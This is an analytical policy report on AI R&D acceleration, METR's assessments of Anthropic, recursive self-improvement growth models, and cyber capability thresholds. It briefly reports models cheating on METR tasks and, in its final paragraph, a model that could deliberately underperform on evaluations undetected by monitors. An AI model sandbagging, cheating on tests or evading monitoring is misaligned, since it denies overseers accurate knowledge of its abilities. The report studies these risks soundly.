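METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has examined Anthropic's judgments about this threshold more closely than anyone else outside the company. Its first review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

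The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so it covered estimates as far apart as 1 percent and 49 percent. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but one never answered the question directly.

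METR worried that following up only with these five could bias the answers. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and the model's months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

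By the summer, the question was whether Anthropic's rate of progress had already doubled. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

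METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's research from the inside. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

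The estimate is very uncertain. METR's main calculation gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. A threshold of exactly 2 is well inside most of these ranges.

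Lewis's objection to general scores also applies to this calculation, because METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index. If the index spaced the models differently, the doubling could become a smaller or larger change. This matters more for a rule that takes effect at a particular number than for METR's broad finding that progress has accelerated.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the policy and METR's findings and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. There is also room to argue about how much of the speedup to credit to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in pace, one simple calculation is that AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. A strict official could say this falls short, while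 a less strict one could note that the policy requires only a plausible link to AI.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim, which was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This commercial concern is reasonable, and it would be stronger in a secret national program. A government could give its own examiners full access, but Congress and the public would have to take the examiners' verdict largely on trust.

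### Measuring the work in hours

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on direct tests of models. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance drops to a chosen level, usually 50 percent.

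Suppose a model completes nearly all tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take eight hours and very few that take a week. Its time horizon is eight hours, even though the model itself might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. Its 80 percent time horizon would be shorter, and that figure matters more to someone who wants to leave the model unattended.

METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew roughly threefold a year. By early 2026 the rate was closer to tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now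 reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

These results make OpenAI's claim about its intern more believable, at least for well-defined tasks with checkable results. A government might be tempted to set its target as a time horizon too, such as one working month (160 hours). On the recent trend, models would reach that about nine months after reaching 27 hours.

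But time horizons are better for tracking a trend than for deciding whether a system has passed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons were much less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be as low as about 12 or as high as about 62. If the error applied equally to every model, it would hardly affect the trend, but it could decide whether a contractor was paid.

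Measurement is also getting harder because models are outgrowing the tasks. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had to build longer ones, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the number of tasks above eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Later in 2026, the strongest models still exceeded the test's range or cheated on it. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. To time three people on each of thirty month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for seven and a half years of skilled work, and a model released in the meantime might make the results obsolete.

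A deeper problem is that tasks are easiest to score when a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is one reason AI has improved so quickly at coding and mathematics. Choosing a new research direction gives no quick signal of success. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added more open-ended tasks, and found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too. But one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

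Ordinary company work may be harder for AI than test tasks because it is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the forecasts implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on another index into time horizons, but the conversion alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large. A program that relied on test scores could therefore overestimate how close it was to replacing a researcher.

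### Choosing what to work on

The case for an automated researcher is weakest on judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of that judgment by asking models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60 percent on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so the best of several models may have reached that score by chance.

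Newer models have not clearly done better. Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models have improved rapidly on coding tasks, so this result suggests that judgment does not automatically improve along with other skills, although one small test on one kind of proposal cannot establish this.

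If people agree with the expert labels only about 77 percent of the time, good judges often disagree about which research is worth doing. The labels also record opinions formed before the research is done, and an unpopular proposal sometimes turns out best. A better test would be to fund both proposals in each pair and compare the results, but this could take years, and someone would still have to judge which results were better.

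Weak judgment limits how much an AI system can speed up research, even if it does everything else very quickly. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, with 90 spent on coding, running experiments and analysis, and 10 on deciding what to do. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the 10 days of decisions would remain, so the project could be at most ten times as fast.

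The general formula is 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*), where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times overall | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI has sped up most of the work, extending it to a few more tasks therefore saves more time than speeding up the same tasks further. OpenAI likewise predicts in its announcement that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. In the example, decisions grow from 10 percent of the project's time to more than half.

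The formula holds the amount of decision-making fixed, which may be too pessimistic. When experiments need little computing power, a team can try all twenty of its ideas instead of arguing about which is best. But the experiments that matter most to a leading developer can require enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits diminish, which would make choosing the right experiments more valuable.

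Cotra calculates that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress accelerates. She calls the figure very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. By the same arithmetic, if judgment took up 10 percent of the work and AI did not speed it up, researchers could work ten times as fast only if AI did everything else instantly. So either judgment takes less time, or AI already helps with it, or the tenfold estimate is too high. METR's doubts about self-reports make an overestimate plausible, but the evidence does not rule out the other explanations.

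METR criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research without automating judgment. It argued that AI progress could still speed up massively if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's later assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

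### The researcher as a deliverable

An automated AI researcher is better specified than AGI. A job description limits the tasks, and officials could add a success rate, a budget and a maximum amount of human help. They would still have to decide how good the researcher must be. A system that matched a competent new employee would be a very different product from one that matched the best scientist in the field, and the two halves of the Commission's definition differed in much the same way. The specification must also describe the system itself. If it described the pace of progress instead, as Anthropic does, officials could not say exactly what a contractor had to deliver.

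No current acceptance test covers the whole job. Time horizons mainly measure well-defined tasks, TASTE covers a small part of judgment, and surveys depend on employees' impressions. In one possible test, several human teams and several copies of the AI system would start with the same model and the same computing power. After six months, an outside examiner would compare the models they built on tests that neither side had seen. The AI copies would have to choose their own experiments, so the test would measure their judgment by its results. It would be expensive, and luck could decide any single comparison, but it would be much more practical than testing "every task".

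An automated researcher works less well as a stopping point. A government could close the construction budget once the system passed its test, as a county does with a bridge, but it would then own an automated researcher and have no plan to use it. OpenAI wants one in order to make "iterative improvements", and Aschenbrenner wants one as a way to reach superintelligence. For both, the main work would continue after delivery, with AI doing more of it.

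An automated AI researcher would benefit its builder unusually quickly, because the builder would also be its first user. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, and by mid-August agents were running for longer than the company's researchers worked. In-house use largely avoids the slow spread through the economy that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But the builder gets faster AI research, which is valuable to a government only if the research produces something it wants. Much of the gain also comes before full automation, since METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress had already doubled while people still directed the work. Completing the automation would matter most if human judgment had by then become the main limit on the speed of research.

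## Is there a critical point at which AI progress sustains itself?

Developers want an automated AI researcher mainly so that it can help build better AI. If the better AI speeds up the next round of research, progress might eventually reach a point where it keeps accelerating without further outside help. That point would be the closest thing in AI to a bomb's critical mass, and a government could try to reach it first.

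The usual name for this feedback is recursive self-improvement, but people use the term loosely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, observes that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement. Toolmakers, for instance, have long used machine tools to make better machine tools. The paper therefore defines a narrower concept, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee this, because each improvement could still be harder to find than the last. Two of the economists explained in a note for METR (2026) that they are interested in the question because AI abilities have grown rapidly for five years and they want to know whether to expect that growth to accelerate.

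### A decade of progress in a year

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress makes AI about 3.2 times as efficient in its use of computing power each year, which compounds to a 100,000-fold gain in a decade. He thinks automated researchers could achieve the same gain in a year or less. He compares this gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

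He expects developers to have enough chips by 2027 to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred that a leading laboratory had. He treats this as a million-fold increase in research effort but allows for bottlenecks, so his argument requires only a tenfold speedup from it.

He considers computing power the most important of these, because automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers do. Aschenbrenner argues that they would waste fewer experiments. They could spend months' worth of work checking code before running it, test ideas on small models, and learn from every previous experiment which ideas were likely to fail. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

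Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury put the opposing case to him. Bradbury argued that university researchers far outnumber the teams at leading laboratories yet contribute less to the most advanced models, probably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them worked on other problems and did not know what the laboratories had learned. That may be true, but it doesn't show that computing power was unimportant, since the academics also lacked it.

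He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would cause a delay of a couple of years. He accepts, too, that efficiency can improve only so far. Another 25 factors of ten are impossible, because developers would then be training a model like GPT-4 with fewer than ten calculations, but he sees no such obstacle to another five factors of ten.

Allowing for all this, Aschenbrenner sketched a slower schedule in which AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, triples the pace of progress about a year later, and brings it to the tenfold pace in 2028 or 2029. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a doubling by October 2026, fits the start of that schedule well. The later steps depend on whether the speedup leads to further speedups.

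### The growth model

Economists who study this question usually weigh two effects against each other. Let *A* be software efficiency, the performance developers get from a given amount of computing power, and *R* be research effort.

1. More effort makes *A* grow faster, but with diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *R* raised to a power, λ. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the pace.
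2. Ideas get harder to find as software improves, so the growth rate falls with *A* raised to another power, β. If β is 0.5, making software four times as efficient halves the pace that the same effort can sustain.
3. Together, these give a growth rate of *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β, where *c* is a constant.
4. Once AI does the research, *R* depends on *A*. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives a growth rate of *c* × *A*^(λ−β).

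If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, each improvement takes longer than the last.

Suppose software efficiency first doubles in six months. If λ − β is 0.2, the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long, or 5.2 months, and the one after that takes 4.5. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the next two take 6.9 and 7.9 months.

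| Doublings | Total improvement | Time if λ − β = 0.2 | Time if λ − β = 0 | Time if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 43 months | 120 months | 605 months |

No real process can become infinitely efficient, so something must slow this one before month 46. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this pattern hyperbolic growth. They expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape, as usually happens in finite systems, but they say nobody knows when those frictions would start to limit automated AI research.

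Even when λ is smaller than β, software keeps improving, and a large initial speedup can produce a large gain. Suppose automation suddenly makes progress ten times as fast as the usual rate Aschenbrenner estimates, and λ − β is −0.2, so the pace then declines. It would take about four years to fall back to the usual rate, by which time software would be 100,000 times as efficient. Human researchers would have needed ten years to achieve the same gain. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that a big one-time gain doesn't require a "fully sustained chain reaction".

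*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, also predicts very fast progress without relying on a critical point. It estimates that the research effort AI systems can supply is on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, because each year the systems need about a tenth as much computing power to run and companies install 2.5 times as much of it to run them. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Once AI's contribution matched that of human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster, perhaps fast enough for a century of technological progress in a decade. But some of this growth comes from new chips, so it would not meet the economists' definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

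### How far the chain reaction comparison holds

The model has a threshold, like the neutron chain reaction that Fermi's team started in 1942. In both, the output of one round becomes the input of the next. The condition λ > β corresponds to each fission causing more than one new fission.

However, a chain reaction just below its threshold dies out, while AI progress just below its threshold continues and only gradually slows. Just above the threshold, a chain reaction grows noticeably within minutes because a generation of neutrons lasts a small fraction of a second, whereas a doubling of software efficiency takes months. If λ − β were 0.02 and the first doubling took six months, the sum of the doubling times would converge to about 36 years, and for the first few years nobody could tell this from steady growth. Researchers could pass the critical point without noticing, and crossing it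 narrowly would bring little benefit.

Fermi's team could also measure how close the pile was to the threshold by counting neutrons, but no instrument measures λ or β. Both summarize how productive research has been, and they can change when researchers exhaust one line of ideas or discover another. An accurate estimate of λ and β could therefore go out of date, whereas the properties of uranium stayed the same while physicists improved their estimates of them.

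### Estimating the returns to research

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses a number, *r*, which equals λ ÷ β in the model above. An *r* above 1 leads to an explosion, and an *r* below 1 leads to what Davidson calls a fizzle. A common way to estimate *r* is to divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If progress stayed steady while inputs grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

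In a rough version of this calculation, Aschenbrenner estimates that efficiency improved 100-fold in four years while the number of relevant researchers at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. Since 100 is 10 squared, efficiency grew twice as fast as the number of researchers in percentage terms, so *r* is about 2.

But he counts only people. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or 256-fold in four years. Suppose that computing power for experiments grew equally fast and matters as much as labor. Combined with the tenfold growth in people, total effort then grew by √(10 × 256), or about 51-fold, and *r* falls to about 1.2. The threshold for acceleration also rises if the supply of chips is fixed. If AI researchers double in number but chips do not, total effort rises only about 1.4-fold, so *r* would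 have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, and at about 1.2 progress would slow down.

The answer reverses again if better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency quadrupled the useful research labor, the threshold would fall back to 1, and an *r* of 1.2 would exceed it. All these inputs are guesses, but none is unreasonable, and AI falls above or below the critical point depending on which ones are used.

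Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data rather than guesswork to estimate how easily research labor can substitute for computing power. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labor was a good substitute, which would allow an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips. When they accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the leading models, labor and computing power were complements, so extra researchers would soon have little to do without more chips. They could not determine from so little data which version is right.

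Estimates of software progress are uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Even the difference between threefold and tenfold a year can double *r*.

Davidson considers whether estimates of *r* are too high because some methods help large models much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method saves only 10 percent on a small training run but makes a much larger one four times as efficient. Past estimates credit the whole gain to the method, but part of it came from growth in computing power, which would be nearly fixed during a software-driven explosion. He thinks the error is small because companies probably measure progress every few months, too short a time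 for training runs to grow much.

In a 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that automating AI research had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, but only a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. They largely share Aschenbrenner's framework, but by their estimate his main prediction had roughly a one-in-five chance of coming true.

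### Is progress already accelerating?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled might be an early sign of self-sustaining acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first link, because AI's contribution to research had grown more than he would have expected from the improvement in the models. They changed his mind only slightly about whether labor can make up for a shortage of chips. As Lorica reports, METR is confident that faster growth in training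 compute does not explain the speedup, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps. But a shortage of chips might cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

There is also a more ordinary explanation for the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress in late 2025, which is that it may have come from a one-time boost from large-scale reasoning training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with comments as recent as METR's assessment, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that increase. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures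 of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Another kind of evidence comes from the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which Pachocki (2026) published on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used in training,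 would suggest a slowdown.

It is hard to know how much of the sevenfold change to credit to AI. In another forum thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, using chips it had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the steep fall is partly a catch-up and should not last.

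Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which later stages of training greatly improved OpenAI's models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared openly released reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose, about half as fast as those of the best open models. The index shows no break in 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

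None of these measurements directly tests for a critical point, because companies kept adding chips and staff throughout. A direct test would hold both constant for a year or two and check whether each doubling of efficiency still took less time than the last. No company is likely to agree to that while competing with others. As an easier substitute, Davidson proposes that companies publish how well each year's methods perform with the previous year's computing power.

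### Would the first country to get there stay ahead?

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would grow exponentially, which they think a durable lead would require. They note that returns diminish in most technologies and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will eventually limit AI. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves.

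In the growth model, the condition for a durable lead appears even stricter than Arbel and Tokson say. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and the leader's software is twice as efficient as its rival's after the first doubling. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio stays at two. If λ − β is 0.2, the ratio grows to about 8 by the leader's tenth doubling and about 270 by its twentieth. If λ − β is −0.2, it shrinks to about 1.2 by the tenth. A country would therefore pull away only if each doubling took less time than the last. The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but Arbel and Tokson have good evidence that AI knowledge leaks.

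They also object that scaling laws show "log-linear, not exponential, returns", meaning that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because each doubling of efficiency would add the same amount of performance, so if the doublings came faster and faster, the gains would too.

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit just because AI helps with it. Besides the limits set by computing power and cost, they say AI may be able to learn some abilities only from people or by acting in the real world, which takes time. They also think researchers tend to work on popular ideas and ignore the ones that lead to breakthroughs. Automation might make this worse, since a million copies of one model could share the same blind spots, although a developer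 could instruct some of them to pursue unpopular ideas.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they "could be wrong about this". They think that if recursive self-improvement did produce unbounded speedups, it might have some sudden effects on the world even while most industries adopted AI slowly, so they want early warning systems for it. This is a substantial concession from critics who hold that no level of AI ability has special significance, and it gives governments a reason to measure the feedback loop whether or not they want to start it. An early warning system also doesn't need to be as accurate as an acceptance test, because a false alarm might take a few weeks to investigate, while a false pass could release billions of dollars to a contractor.

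### A threshold that rivals might defend

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that governments should try to prevent this process. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes an "intelligence recursion", in which a state hands AI research over to AI systems that improve themselves at machine speed. The state might lose control of the result, or it might gain a superintelligence it could use to dominate every other country.

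"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the critical point mainly as something to deter. It argues that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to respond, first by spying and covertly corrupting its training runs, then with cyberattacks, and in the extreme by bombing its data centers. The paper calls the likely standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It warns against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because the site would be hard to hide and would invite such attacks.

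But deterrence also requires a line that both sides can recognize. A rival cannot observe λ and β, so it would have to judge by outward signs, such as a huge new data center or well-known researchers disappearing into a secure site. The rival might attack a program that was far from self-sustaining acceleration, or fail to notice one that had already achieved it on existing chips.

The leading developers have begun to discuss setting their own limits. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that each company set limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until it has reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".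 Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss to set limits, including that it does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. If Ivanov's results for open models also apply to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

### Can a process be a deliverable?

A self-sustaining process can, in principle, be a project's defined end product. Fermi's team set out to produce a self-sustaining nuclear reaction and did so. An AI program's contract could, for example, require software efficiency to double three times, each time faster than the last, with chips and human staff held constant.

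Testing this would be much harder than reading a neutron counter. In the two cases above, three doublings take about 16 months if progress is accelerating and about 21 months if it is slowing, and current estimates of software efficiency are too imprecise to tell the two apart reliably. The examiner would also have to let the process run to test it. By the end, the software would be eight times as efficient as at the start, so a government worried about losing control would be taking much of the risk before it knew whether the system had passed.

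The point at which AI progress sustains itself is also an awkward place to stop. A government could close the construction program because the process would need no more builders, but someone would still have to decide how long to let it run. Fermi could shut down his pile and restart it another day without losing anything, but a government that had started self-sustaining AI progress to beat a rival would be reluctant to stop while the rival's AI was still improving.

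The value of self-sustaining AI progress would also depend on what it produced. After Fermi's experiment, the Manhattan Project took another two and a half years to produce a weapon. Faster AI research might shorten such a delay considerably, but a defense ministry would still have to say what it wanted the resulting AI to do.

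## Could a military or cyber capability be the target?

A defense ministry could ask for an AI system with one strategic ability, such as breaking into an enemy's military networks, whether or not the system could also do calculus or remember earlier conversations. That target would be much narrower than AGI, and its purpose would be closer to the atomic bomb's.

### Wonder weapons

Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organization RAND, described such an ability to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, he warned that AGI might give one country a large first-mover advantage by suddenly producing a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defenses that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, where the phrase comes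 from, a splendid first strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate.

Mitre listed a broader shift in military power as a separate problem. As armed forces adopt AI at scale, the balance could change between, for example, forces that hide and forces that search for them. This shift would depend on adoption, as the benefits of electricity did, whereas a wonder weapon would be useful almost as soon as somebody built it, as the bomb was.

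He advised the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving military operators AI systems, computing power and suitable networks to experiment with, but he did not say how anyone would build the weapon. Such experiments are a sensible way to find out whether there is a weapon to build, but a government needs to know that before it starts a crash program. Frisch and Peierls had described what a uranium bomb would do before any government committed to building one.

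### A lead that rivals could not resist

Advocates of a race usually expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals could not resist the winner. Aschenbrenner predicts that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and ask what follows from it.

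They identify two conditions for a decisive advantage. Military ability would have to leap forward very quickly, because "advantage is necessarily relative" and rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a weaker country could still threaten to destroy its attacker's cities.

If both conditions held, Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to spy on the project or attack it, much as *Superintelligence Strategy* does. They point out that successful spying would remove the advantage, while good security would make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Katzke and Futerman also expect that such a rapid leap would make the system harder to control, and that the few people in charge of it would gain enormous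 power at home.

They conclude that two well-informed countries would both prefer not to race, and illustrate this with a simple game. Each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this result depends on how much a government values winning alone. If it expected to keep control of the weapon and scored a solo victory at 12, it would race whatever its rival did.

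*The Manhattan Trap* argues against building the weapon but doesn't show that one can't be defined. It also concerns superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman chose as the clearest case of a decisive advantage. They think the advantage from AGI might go to whichever country spread it through its economy. A hacking system well short of superintelligence would be even less likely to undo nuclear deterrence.

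### When a warning line becomes a goal

AI developers have already described dangerous abilities, though as warnings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Like Anthropic's policy, it sets thresholds, called High and Critical, that trigger stronger safeguards. When its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI expanded testing, brought in outside experts and added security controls.

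A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. The evidence was preliminary and only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. It released Astra two days later but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

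"Cannot rule out" is a good enough standard for a warning, but a contractor paid on it could collect the money as long as nobody proved that the system had failed. If Congress made the Critical level its goal, officials would need proof that a system had reached it. They would also have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened", because a cautious developer can leave those words vague and treat doubtful cases as dangerous, while a contractor would prefer to count them as successes.

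A goal also gives developers a reason to train for the test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, and experts found that it could break through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the original score was not just memorization. OpenAI had this concern even though nobody was paying it to reach 100 percent. A contractor with a deadline would have much more reason to let test material slip into training.

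Warning tests have the opposite weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company's researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. A model that did this uninstructed could hide a dangerous ability. A government that used the same threshold as a goal and a warning would have to guard against both inflated and deflated scores.

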